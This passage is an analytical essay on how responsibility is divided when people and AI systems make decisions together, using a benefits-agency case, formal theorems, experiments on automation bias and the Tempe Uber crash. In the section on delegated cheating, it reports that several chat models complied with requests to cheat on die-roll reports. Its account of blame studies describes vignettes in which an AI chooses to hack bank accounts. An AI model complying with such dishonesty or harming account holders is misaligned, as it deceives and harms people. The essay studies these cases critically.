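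If each of the five parties at the benefits agency could have prevented the wrong outcome alone, all five are responsible for it. If all five erred and any one error was enough to cause that outcome, none of them is responsible, because correcting one error would have left the others in place.

Naumov and Tao prove that when everyone knows what has happened so far, a process for making a yes-or-no decision has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which, however the process unfolds, at some point one person can single-handedly choose either outcome. For example, a dean who can approve or reject a proposal may instead pass it to a committee of three, which decides by majority vote. No committee member is responsible for the result, but the dean is, because the dean could have decided it alone. A director who hands a decision to a model and a review panel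 is responsible for much the same reason.

Too many responsible people can also be a problem. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) say responsibility is diffused when two or more parties could each have prevented an outcome. If the US President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, either could have prevented the bill's failure, so each can blame the other. Naumov and Tao prove that when parties act in turn and see all earlier moves, the only way to avoid diffusion is an elected dictatorship, in which the parties' moves select one of them to decide alone. With just two parties, one of them must control the outcome from the start.

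For exactly one person to be responsible for each outcome of such a process, somebody must therefore have the final say. At the agency, that would probably be the caseworker. But Naumov and Tao add that a responsible person must also have known how to prevent the outcome. In another of their examples, Alice holds a short straw and a long one, and Bob must draw. If he draws the short straw, he could have avoided it by choosing the other, but he didn't know which was which. A caseworker who cannot tell which flags are wrong is in much the same position, unless they reject all 200.

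Braham and van Hees use a less demanding test in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018). A person is responsible for an outcome if they could act intentionally, contributed causally to the outcome, and had an alternative that made their contribution less likely. A responsibility void is an outcome for which nobody meets this test. For example, suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and go to different places. If both places were equally likely, neither friend could have made a failed meeting less likely, so neither is responsible for it.

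Braham and van Hees prove that, within a large class of procedures, those without a dictator can avoid responsibility voids only if they allow fragmentation, where people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, a hiring committee's vote ends in a three-way tie between Ben and Alice, who are social choice theorists, and Charlie, who is an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice shares responsibility for hiring a social choice theorist, but not for hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie shares responsibility for hiring a man, but not for hiring a social choice theorist.

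Responsibility at the agency is better described as fragmented than as missing. The supplier can answer for the kinds of claimants the model tends to pick out, the analyst for the number of files it flags, and the caseworker for confirming the flag on this claimant's file. Even if all three answer honestly and in full, the claimant may find that nobody answers for the lost income.

### A theorem about feedback loops

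Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that once machines become autonomous enough, no acceptable way of dividing responsibility exists. They require any division to satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: only those whose actions affected the outcome can have a share.
- Foreseeability bound: nobody's share can be larger than the probability they could have given the outcome, knowing what they knew and what they were about to do.
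- Non-vacuity: at least one party's share must reach some minimum size.
- Completeness: all the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies only where people and machines form a feedback loop. The agency would have such a loop if the model kept adjusting to the caseworker's confirmations while the caseworker relied on the model's scores. If people review a machine's output but the machine receives no feedback from them, the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the machine is.

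Autonomy here is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the machine acts outside what its supervisors would approve, and the other measures how far its beliefs are independent of theirs. A diagnostic model with values of 0.30 and 0.85, for example, has an autonomy of 0.255. Let *a* be the lowest autonomy of any machine in such a loop, and let *n* be the number of parties, human and machine, in the smallest loop. The argument then runs as follows:

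1. Nobody in the loop can foresee its result with a probability above 1 − *a*.
2. By the foreseeability bound, nobody's share can exceed 1 − *a* either.
3. Nobody outside the loop affects this result, so the shares can add up to at most *n* × (1 − *a*).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two parties and 0.75 for a loop of four. With four parties and an autonomy of 0.75, the largest possible total is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is just enough. At an autonomy of 0.8, the largest possible total is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so a fifth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. In an invented trading system whose smallest loop has three parties, Tibebu and Shemtaga raised the autonomy from 0.621 to 0.7, which lowered the largest possible total from 1.137 to 0.9 and left a tenth of the responsibility with nobody. They also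 ran the formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which tests whether the model is consistent but not whether it describes real organisations.

The theorem allows machines to hold shares of responsibility. If only people can be responsible, as most writers on the subject believe, the limits on autonomy are much tighter. For example, a loop of one caseworker and one model with an autonomy of 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5, but the caseworker's share can be at most 0.6, so the model would have to hold the other 0.4. With only one person in the loop, any autonomy leaves some responsibility that no human can hold.

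The first step of the argument does not hold in general. It implies that if autonomy is 1, nobody can give the result a probability above 0. But someone who knows nothing about how a coin will land can still give heads a probability of 0.5. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive the limit from how little the parties know about one another, but a common outcome is easy to foresee even if its causes are obscure. An agency that has seen a model get 2% of its flags wrong can foresee more wrong flags without understanding the model.

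The axioms also conflict in cases without machines. Suppose someone puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. The chance of death was one in six, so the shooter's share of responsibility can be at most 1/6. If nobody else contributed, nobody can hold the remaining 5/6, so the shares cannot add up to 1. Most people would say the shooter is fully responsible. The impossibility therefore comes more from the axioms than from anything special about artificial agents.

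### Whether the shares must add up

Tibebu and Shemtaga defend completeness by arguing that unassigned responsibility is a failure of governance. They also consider requiring a smaller total, which raises the threshold but does not remove it. For example, if the shares have to add up to only 0.8, the threshold for a loop of four rises from 0.75 to 0.8.

Many philosophers reject the idea that there is a fixed total of responsibility to divide. Michael Zimmerman, whom Kiener quotes, says that responsibility is not like a pie that gives each person a smaller slice when more people join in. Suppose two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Each assassin is fully, though not solely, responsible for the death, and neither can reasonably claim to be only half responsible because the other was there.

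Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each assassin 1/2 in this case and 1 if both bullets were needed to kill. Kiener reports an argument by the philosopher Sara Bernstein that the comparison depends on what causation is. When both bullets are needed, each assassin contributes more if causing something means making a difference to it, but less if it means transferring energy. The formula does not divide up a fixed total of responsibility. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later paper on the same measure, points out that its scores do not behave like probabilities. For example, the six voters on the winning side of a 6–5 vote have a combined score of 6.

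Tibebu and Shemtaga support completeness by citing the legal practice of holding each of several defendants liable for the whole of a harm. But this practice seems to count against completeness, since the shares would add up to more than 1. Completeness makes more sense for compensation than for blame, which does not have to add up to a fixed total. A victim who has lost £1,000 should normally receive £1,000, however many people were at fault.

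If many people can each be fully responsible, a long chain of contributors may leave too many responsible people, which Kiener calls "responsibility abundance". He argues that anyone who contributes to a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they did nothing wrong. In his example, Carol's software misclassifies a gap in the fog as clear weather and speeds a car up. Dan has fitted the same car with fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. The car would not have crashed without both the software and the tyres, so Kiener holds that Carol and Dan both owe the victims an explanation.

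Kiener thinks this creates a dilemma, because questioning everyone in a long chain is impractical and picking out a few is arbitrary. But he also says it may be right to approach those with more responsibility first, and if so, the choice need not be arbitrary. His argument is more convincing about accountability than about culpability, since Carol and Dan can both give a full account and still not be to blame.

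### Holding the organisation responsible

If responsibility has no fixed total, the shares can also add up to less than seems called for. Da Silva mentions the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the Mount Erebus plane crash as possible examples. Individuals were responsible in both cases, but their combined responsibility may seem too small for the harm. One possible answer is that the organisation is responsible for the rest.

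Philip Pettit defended this view with the case of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a British ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. An inquiry found failures throughout the company, but the manslaughter case against its employees collapsed, partly because the company's poor communication made it hard to prove that senior staff knew about the danger.

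Pettit also argued that a group can be responsible for a decision when none of its members is. Imagine a panel of three that may stop a benefit only if the claimant had extra income, the income was above the limit and the claimant knew it had to be reported. Each member thinks a different one of these conditions is false. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the panel stops the benefit even though all three members think the claimant should keep it.

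Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, object that such conclusions are drawn too quickly. The panel members could have noticed the result and asked for a vote on the final decision, and whoever designed the procedure may be indirectly to blame. But if the same people got the same result every week and no one had the job of reviewing the procedure, it would be natural to criticise the organisation as well.

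Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge its options, and has the control needed to choose between them. The benefits agency plausibly meets all three conditions. Its appeals office may know how often tribunals overturn the agency's decisions, while its analyst knows where the threshold is. If the two never speak, neither may be much to blame, but the agency can be at fault for failing to bring this information together.

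In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compares AI systems with corporations. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can themselves be responsible or someone else has taken on the liability for them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a long-standing worry that blaming a group is unfair to members who did not cause the harm. Fining a public agency also raises a practical problem, because the fine would come out of public money, possibly including the money for benefits, while the people who approved the model might lose nothing. It is therefore more defensible to blame the organisation as well as the individuals responsible than to blame it instead of them.

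It also works best inside a single organisation. The supplier, the agency and the firm running the bank-matching agent do not deliberate or choose as a group. Each may have followed its contract and assumed that another was checking for errors. The problem of many hands then recurs among organisations rather than officials.

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the AI responsibility gap is one of these older problems. If only individuals can be responsible, it is the problem of many hands. Otherwise, it is a question about which collective agents can be responsible. This view fits most of the systems that companies and governments use, since teams build them and organisations decide what they are for.

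The idea that responsibility is spread across many people fits less well when only one person is involved. Someone might write a learning program at home, train it on their own data and let it trade with their own money. If it then manipulates a market in a way they did not anticipate, there are no colleagues or company to share the blame. Whether the programmer is to blame depends on what they could have foreseen and prevented, which is the question Matthias raised about machines that learn.

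## What happens to the people who stay in the decision

The caseworker at the benefits agency formally has the final say on every flag, but someone in that position can still lose most of the judgment that used to go with that authority. This can result, without anyone intending it, from how a file arrives, how much time there is to read it and what happens to someone who disagrees.

Calling the caseworker responsible can mean three things. Felt responsibility is the caseworker's sense of having made the decision. Attributed responsibility is what claimants, managers, journalists or courts assign. Actual responsibility depends on what the caseworker controlled and knew. *Rethinking personhood and agency* notes that people sometimes feel in control when they are not, and sometimes don't feel in control when they play a central part in events. So neither experiments in which people feel less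 responsible when working with a machine nor surveys in which observers blame the user show how responsible the person actually is.

### Signing without judging

Before a benefits agency adopts a model, a caseworker has to work out whether each claimant is entitled to the money. Once the model supplies an answer with each file, the caseworker only has to decide whether there is a good enough reason to reject that answer, and this narrower question is easier to skip.

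For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States who regularly use AI systems in healthcare, finance or management. A recruiting director said that the team usually goes with the system's recommendation, and that once it has appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

Time pressure strengthens the default. The caseworker has 480 minutes a day for 200 files, or 2.4 minutes each. Suppose a proper check takes 20 minutes. Checking 20 files properly takes 400 minutes and leaves about 27 seconds for each of the others. If 2% of flags are wrong, the model wrongly flags four claimants a day on average, but the 20 checks will turn up an error only about one day in three. On the other days the careful work changes nothing, and the caseworker comes to see checking as a waste of time.

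*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments on time pressure. In one, people assigned unmanned vehicles to missions with automated advice, and they noticed fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. In the other, people screened X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Having less time hurt their performance with or without automated help, but automated help also gives a hurried person an answer they can simply accept.

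Disagreeing with the system can also be slower and riskier for the caseworker than agreeing. If confirming a flag takes one click but rejecting it requires a ten-minute note, each rejection uses up the time for four files. The caseworker is also more exposed to blame for overriding a correct flag, which is a visible personal mistake, than for following the system and confirming a wrong one.

People do not always follow the default, however. Two crew members at a multinational chain told Lee and colleagues that somebody comes in to check whether they are following the scheduling system. One of them said the crew follows it for a while after each visit and then goes back to doing what it prefers. Doctors in the study, by contrast, treated evaluating and overriding the system's suggestions as a normal part of their work, and a radiologist said that doctors still make the final call. It seems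 to matter whether a workplace expects people to disagree with the machine and gives them room to do it.

A caseworker who rarely works up a file from scratch also has less to compare a flag with, even without any lasting loss of professional skill. Reliable systems make this worse because they give people few errors to find. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1993 experiment in which people using highly reliable automation detected few of its failures, and a 2007 study suggesting that a system that recommends a decision can mislead people more than one that only presents information.

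In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) warns that people who supervise drone swarms in disaster response may remain formally responsible while losing the conditions they need in practice to interrupt the system, dissent from it or read the situation differently.

A caseworker in that position has little control over whether any one flag is right, but may still control other things, such as whether to tell a manager that nobody can check a file in 2.4 minutes. Whoever set the pace bears more responsibility, because they knew, or could have known, how it would affect the checks.

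### Getting a machine to cheat

People can also use a machine to do something they would be reluctant to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a standard measure of cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned more for higher reported numbers, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine report them, giving it instructions in one of three forms.

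| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | Every rule matched the roll | About 75% |
| By choosing one of three sets of training data | Choosing the accurate set | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | Choosing maximum accuracy | About 15% |

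Köbis and colleagues think people cheat less when they have to spell out the cheating, because that makes it harder to see themselves as honest. With a dial, they can ask for profit without telling the machine how to get it.

Part of the drop in honesty from 95% to 15% may come from how the study measured it. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who turned it at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time, almost the same as the study's 15%. But the effect is probably real, because the main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported numbers instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

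In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did showed much the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated whatever form the instructions took.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI agent. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. The result was again null, with no evidence that people asked the AI agent for more cheating than the human one. Vagueness seems to have mattered more than whether the agent was human.

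Köbis and colleagues paid 975 people to carry out the instructions. Of those told to cheat fully, about half refused, although refusing cost them money. In the working-paper version of the study, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may refuse more often. A flat prohibition added to the end of the instructions reduced compliance more than any other safeguard tested. An organisation that replaces a junior employee with a program may lose someone who would have refused to cheat.

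In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave people $10 to divide with a stranger and let them involve ChatGPT in the transfer, although this took much longer. About 35% did, and they gave significantly less than the others. Generous people were found to be more likely to involve the AI, which counts against the explanation that those who involved it were meaner to begin with. People who saw the AI as more responsible were also more likely to use it.

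Someone may feel less responsible after turning the dial to profit, but that feeling is a poor excuse. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a machine trained on each set of data would do, the most common answers were correct. People who picked the dishonest data could therefore have known what they were asking for, and they were free to pick other data.

### Feeling less responsible

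The sense of agency is the feeling of causing things through one's own voluntary actions. Researchers can ask people about it directly, but people may give the answer that makes them look good. Researchers can also measure it indirectly by asking participants to estimate the delay between an action and its result. The delay seems shorter to people who acted voluntarily than to people who were passive, an effect called intentional binding, so a shorter estimate suggests a stronger sense of agency.

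In a 2012 flight simulation that Salatino and colleagues describe, this measure of agency fell as the level of automation rose. Newer studies at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels have examined moral decisions. In the experiment on time constraints, 36 cadets and officers played drone operators. On each trial they had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without a recommendation from an AI, and then rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

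The average rating was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. Time pressure lowered it from 73.3 to 70.8. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference with AI was only 3% of the scale, and participants still felt largely responsible. Salatino and colleagues had also expected participants under time pressure to rely on the AI and decide differently, but they report only that the type of situation affected the rate of attacks. Participants attacked in 96% of the trials where an attack was clearly justified, 60% of the morally difficult ones and 2% of those where they should have held back.

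*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), a related experiment by the same researchers, tested an aggressive AI and a cautious one. The AI's advice did influence what cadets chose in morally difficult situations. Cadets again said they felt less responsible when either AI was involved, yet the indirect measure showed a stronger sense of agency in the difficult situations. A person can evidently report less responsibility without losing the sense of having acted, so the "sense of responsibility" may have several parts that AI affects differently.

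Other results suggest that being one step removed from a victim can matter even when the intermediary is a human rather than a machine. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), participants either gave an order to deliver a painful shock or passed on somebody else's. Their sense of agency did not differ between the two roles, whether a robot or a human carried out the order. In both roles, brain regions linked to empathy were less active than in people who delivered the shock directly.

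Feeling in control also does not necessarily lead people to take control. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports a study of self-driving cars in which drivers who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of the road. Drivers generally accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take over in an emergency. Staff whose employer reminds them that they are responsible may therefore become more willing to say so without becoming much more likely to act.

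Some evidence suggests the opposite. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to imagine processing bank loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. Participants then learned that the team had discriminated against applicants, but not who had caused it. Those with an AI teammate took more responsibility, 47.8 out of 100, compared with 40.8 for those with a human teammate. A later study with 296 people found a larger difference, 58.9 compared with 48.5.

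These results are compatible with the military ones because the comparisons differ. The cadets decided with an AI or alone, while the imaginary loan officers worked with an AI or with another person. Sharing a decision may make people feel less responsible, but sharing it with a machine may reduce that feeling less than sharing it with a human. No experiment described here compared deciding alone, with an AI and with another person. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not preregister their studies, and their participants only imagined making a mistake.

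### Whom observers blame

Early experiments on this question often involved cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about fatal crashes in vehicles that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than they did for the same mistake in other cases. Later studies of automated vehicles have had mixed results, and some found that people blame the system more than the human.

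*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies that help explain why the answers vary. British and American participants read about losses from hacked bank accounts and rated how much each party caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how far it could have foreseen the loss. The first study gave 50 people a single story, in which a user told an AI to make money and the AI chose to hack accounts. The second, with 52 to 56 people per group, varied how much the AI decided. A third study, with about 80 people per group, swapped the roles of human and AI.

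| Who decided what | Blame for the human (0–100) | Blame for the AI (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| A user told an AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| A user told an AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| An AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| An AI told a person to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 57 |
| An AI told a person to make money, and the person chose hacking | 94 | About 25 |

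People mostly blamed whoever chose the crime. But when one party ordered it and the other knowingly carried it out, they blamed the human more, whichever role the human had. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following orders as less free than a person doing the same. Judgments of causation did not change significantly when the AI chose the goal as well as the method.

The fourth study added a developer who had either ignored worrying test results or skipped the tests. Participants considered the developer an important cause in both versions and judged the user less harshly than when the story had no developer. Their judgments of the AI hardly changed. In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. When the AI had chosen to hack, this description lowered the user's blame rating from 50 to 28, even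 though the user's actions were the same.

That last result is hard to defend as a judgment of what the user deserved. As the example of the two assassins showed, one person's responsibility does not have to shrink because others share it. Participants could have given everyone a high score, but they behaved partly as if there were a fixed amount of responsibility to divide. A company could exploit this by describing its product as many separate parts.

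The way a system is described can also change whom people hold responsible for harm. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) reports an experiment in which Petersen and Almor described the same kind of system either as an adviser, "Dr. AI", or as a tool that someone used. The effect was stronger among participants with little experience of such systems.

It is clear who chose what in the bank-account stories, but it may be much less clear after a wrong decision at the benefits agency. Nyilasy and colleagues studied that kind of ambiguity by asking 602 people to judge an employee in a loan team. Participants gave the employee 11 to 14 points more responsibility if the teammate was an AI than if it was a person. In another study of 601 people, the difference was about 9 points when participants judged somebody else and 10 when they imagined themselves in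 the job. Participants saw the AI as having less autonomy, which Nyilasy and colleagues think explains the difference.

So observers may blame a machine that visibly chose to do wrong, but still blame the human when nobody can tell whose mistake it was. The second situation is more worrying for the caseworker, because their signature is on the file and the model's part in the decision may be hard to reconstruct.

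Advice from a machine may also offer no special protection from punishment. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports that observers punished people who followed selfish advice no less when the advice came from a human than when it came from an AI. Observers held human advisers slightly more responsible than AI advisers (37.8 against 35.7), but a difference of two points has little practical importance.

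### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's moral crumple zone, a person instead absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technical system and the organisation behind it.

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) discusses the crash of Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. A co-pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Elish does not deny that the pilots made mistakes. But because of automation, they had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, and they had to take over at the most difficult moment. Blaming only the pilots leaves out the people who designed that arrangement.

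A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over an outcome but whom people blamed as if they had much more. A survey of blame can support only the claim about blame, but establishing how much control the person had requires investigating the particular case.

Longo argues that people tend to blame the operator nearest the system unless the organisation specifies in advance which role is responsible for what. The experiments suggest that this is likely when the cause is unclear, but not inevitable. Carro and Lagnado's participants readily blamed the AI and the developer when they knew what each had done. An inquiry that traces decisions back through a company may therefore change whom the public blames.

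### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system hit her at about 39 miles per hour and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator in the driver's seat, was there to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault, published its findings in 2019. The system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed it discarded the record of how she had been moving, so it did not predict her path in time. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. With 1.2 seconds left,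 the system detected an imminent collision, but a feature meant to prevent needless braking delayed its response by one second. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving.

Vasquez was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down repeatedly during the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact, too late to avoid it. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to the show and checking work messages on another device.

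The board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks poorly, supervising operators ineffectively, and doing too little to prevent automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one the previous autumn, and it rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing them. The board also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

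Arizona had actively sought such tests. In 2015, Governor Doug Ducey told state agencies to support them, and in 2016 he publicly welcomed Uber after California revoked the registrations of the company's test cars. Eight days after the crash, he suspended Uber's permission to test in the state.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person to face criminal charges, for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

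Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, writing before the case ended, object that the legal process relied on too narrow an idea of control, treating Vasquez as the one in control because the car would have responded if she had braked or steered. They also ask whose plans and goals the car's behaviour reflected. Uber intended to develop features that were not yet safe by testing them on public roads, and the Arizona authorities made this possible because they wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that it seems fair to place some blame on both Uber and the authorities, at least until they offer a good answer, and that both owe Herzberg's relatives and the public an explanation.

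Blame requires more than having a goal that a dangerous activity serves. A state can reasonably want new industries, and any company that tests cars on public roads exposes people to some risk. The safety board's findings make a better case against Uber because they identify precautions it could have taken. It could have kept the second operator, reviewed the recordings or designed the system to expect people crossing in the middle of a road. The case against Arizona is similar but weaker, since the state had less influence over what happened in the car and probably knew less about it.

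Vasquez only partly fits the description of a moral crumple zone. Her task was to watch the road, and she could have done it, whereas the Air France pilots faced a sudden emergency that their training had not covered. But people are known to do badly at this task for hours on end, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed her looking down. One can accept that she was at fault and still think it wrong that a criminal court considered only her fault.

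### Rules that require a person to check

A natural reaction to Tempe is to demand that a human supervise every such system, and many governments have made similar rules for their own algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 of these policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, since they often accept bad recommendations and override good ones. He also argues that the policies create a false sense of security, which helps agencies justify using algorithms that may be unfit for the purpose.

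The two flaws together can shift blame to front-line staff. If claimants complain that the benefits agency's model is unreliable, the director can answer that a caseworker reviews every flag. If a wrong flag then gets through, the caseworker can be blamed for missing it in the same review that was used to justify the model. This can happen even if the director sincerely believes that the review works.

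Green's argument is compatible with keeping people in these decisions. Some reviewers catch errors, and a claimant whose payments stop without human involvement has nobody to appeal to before the money is gone. Green asks that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. At the benefits agency, someone could add files with known errors to the queue and count how many the caseworkers reject in 2.4 minutes. If they reject almost none, the signature is a weak safeguard, and it would be unfair to treat it as full acceptance of responsibility.

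Among the workers in Lee and colleagues' study, the five in finance were closest to the caseworker's position, but they had even less power in one respect, because an automated system approved or denied each loan and they had to tell the customer. Two of them described bankruptcies that had followed medical problems or natural disasters. Their experience suggested that the system had missed something important in these cases, but they had few ways to add the information or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which the worker still answers for the outcome after the power to decide it has moved to the system.

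Five people are too few to show how common this is, and the study did not measure whether customers blamed them, but it does show what their position is like. One banker said customers don't ask the system why it turned them down; "they're asking me." A loan officer remembered two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. All he could tell the other was that he didn't know why, and that he was sorry.

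## Explaining a decision that a machine helped to make

The loan officer who could only apologise to his friend had done nothing wrong, but he still owed his friend an explanation and couldn't give one. Moral accountability, the duty to explain one's reasons to others, can fail even when nobody deserves blame.

### Why people want to be able to answer

Most why-questions are harmless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the examples of asking someone why they turned down a job offer or started guitar lessons. A good answer gives a reason in favour of the choice, such as the job's long commute. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that asking and answering such questions builds trust, and that people who expect them pay more attention to how their conduct affects others.

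The legal philosopher John Gardner thought that being able to answer was more basic than being open to blame. In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, he calls it "basic responsibility" and defines it as the ability to explain oneself. *The Mark of Responsibility* (Gardner, 2004) starts from the observation that people want a justification for their wrongs or, failing that, an excuse. One obvious motive is to avoid punishment, but Gardner thought there was another. *Excuses and Responsibility* (2008), a report of one of his talks, explains it by comparing excuses with insanity pleas. Both can spare a defendant punishment, but a defendant who offers an excuse still claims to act for reasons. Pleading insanity gives up that claim, which some defendants find deeply shameful.

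A caseworker who tells a claimant "the computer flagged you" may avoid blame, but this answer is closer to an insanity plea than to an ordinary excuse. It implies that the caseworker has no reasons worth asking about. The claimant is left without an explanation, and the caseworker loses the standing of someone who can answer for the decision.

Gardner's idea does not cover everything that people call responsibility. In an article on Gardner's theory, Figueroa Rubio argues that it makes some types of responsibility hard to understand. For example, a manufacturer that must pay for an accident that was nobody's fault may have nothing to explain. But the idea shows why a missing explanation matters even if the victim has received compensation and nobody was at fault.

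### A diagnosis without reasons

A patient who asks "Why do you think I have cancer?" normally hears about a shadow on a scan or the result of a test. A doctor who relies on a neural network may have no such answer. Developers train the network on scans with known diagnoses, adjusting its weights until its outputs match those diagnoses. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a Google system trained on 91,000 mammograms that missed 9.4% fewer cancers than American radiologists and raised 5.7% fewer false alarms. Developers can measure such error rates without knowing what in a particular mammogram led the network to label it cancerous. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that doctors who use these systems will lose both the ability to explain a diagnosis and the willingness to discuss it.

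Lang and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies the tumour as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

This radiologist can tell the family that he relied on the system because it is right more often than he is, which explains his conduct and may even justify it. He cannot tell them why the tumour seemed benign, because it did not seem benign to him. The family will probably want both explanations, and the one he can give may sound like a way of avoiding the other.

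Making the network easier to understand would help him, but opacity is only one reason someone may be unable to explain a decision. A company may understand its software but refuse to describe it, to stop rivals from copying it or to keep customers dependent on its support. In a long chain of decisions, each person may understand their own part while nobody can say whose reasons led to the result. Sometimes an explanation exists, but nobody has the time or incentive to give it, or it is nobody's job to do so. A hospital could buy a fully transparent program and still give its doctors too little time to discuss the results.

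These causes call for different remedies. Research into how networks work doesn't reveal a model that its supplier keeps secret, and a contract that forces the supplier to disclose the model helps little if the supplier doesn't understand it either. Neither remedy gives the doctor more time. The loan officer may have faced any of these obstacles. Even if the bank's scoring formula were short enough to fit on a single page, he might never see it.

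### Three kinds of explanation

"Explanation" can mean at least three things: how a system produced its output, what change in the input would have altered that output, and what reasons justify acting on it. A friend explaining why they turned down a job gives only the third kind.

Suppose the benefits agency replaces its model with a simple points system that anybody can inspect. Every file starts with 30 points. A claimant gets 25 points for earnings that vary from month to month, 10 for each change of address in the past year and 8 for a new bank account. The system flags any file with more than 80 points. One claimant has irregular earnings, two changes of address and a new bank account, so the file has 83 points.

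| What the claimant might ask | What the agency can answer |
|---|---|
| How did the system reach this result? | 30 + 25 + 20 + 8 = 83, which is more than 80 |
| What would have changed the result? | With one change of address, the score would have been 73 and the system would not have flagged the file |
| Why are you stopping my money? | No answer so far |

The first two answers are complete and true, but moving house twice does not make anyone ineligible for benefits. Earning more than the rules allow would be a reason to stop the payments, but the score does not establish that the claimant did so.

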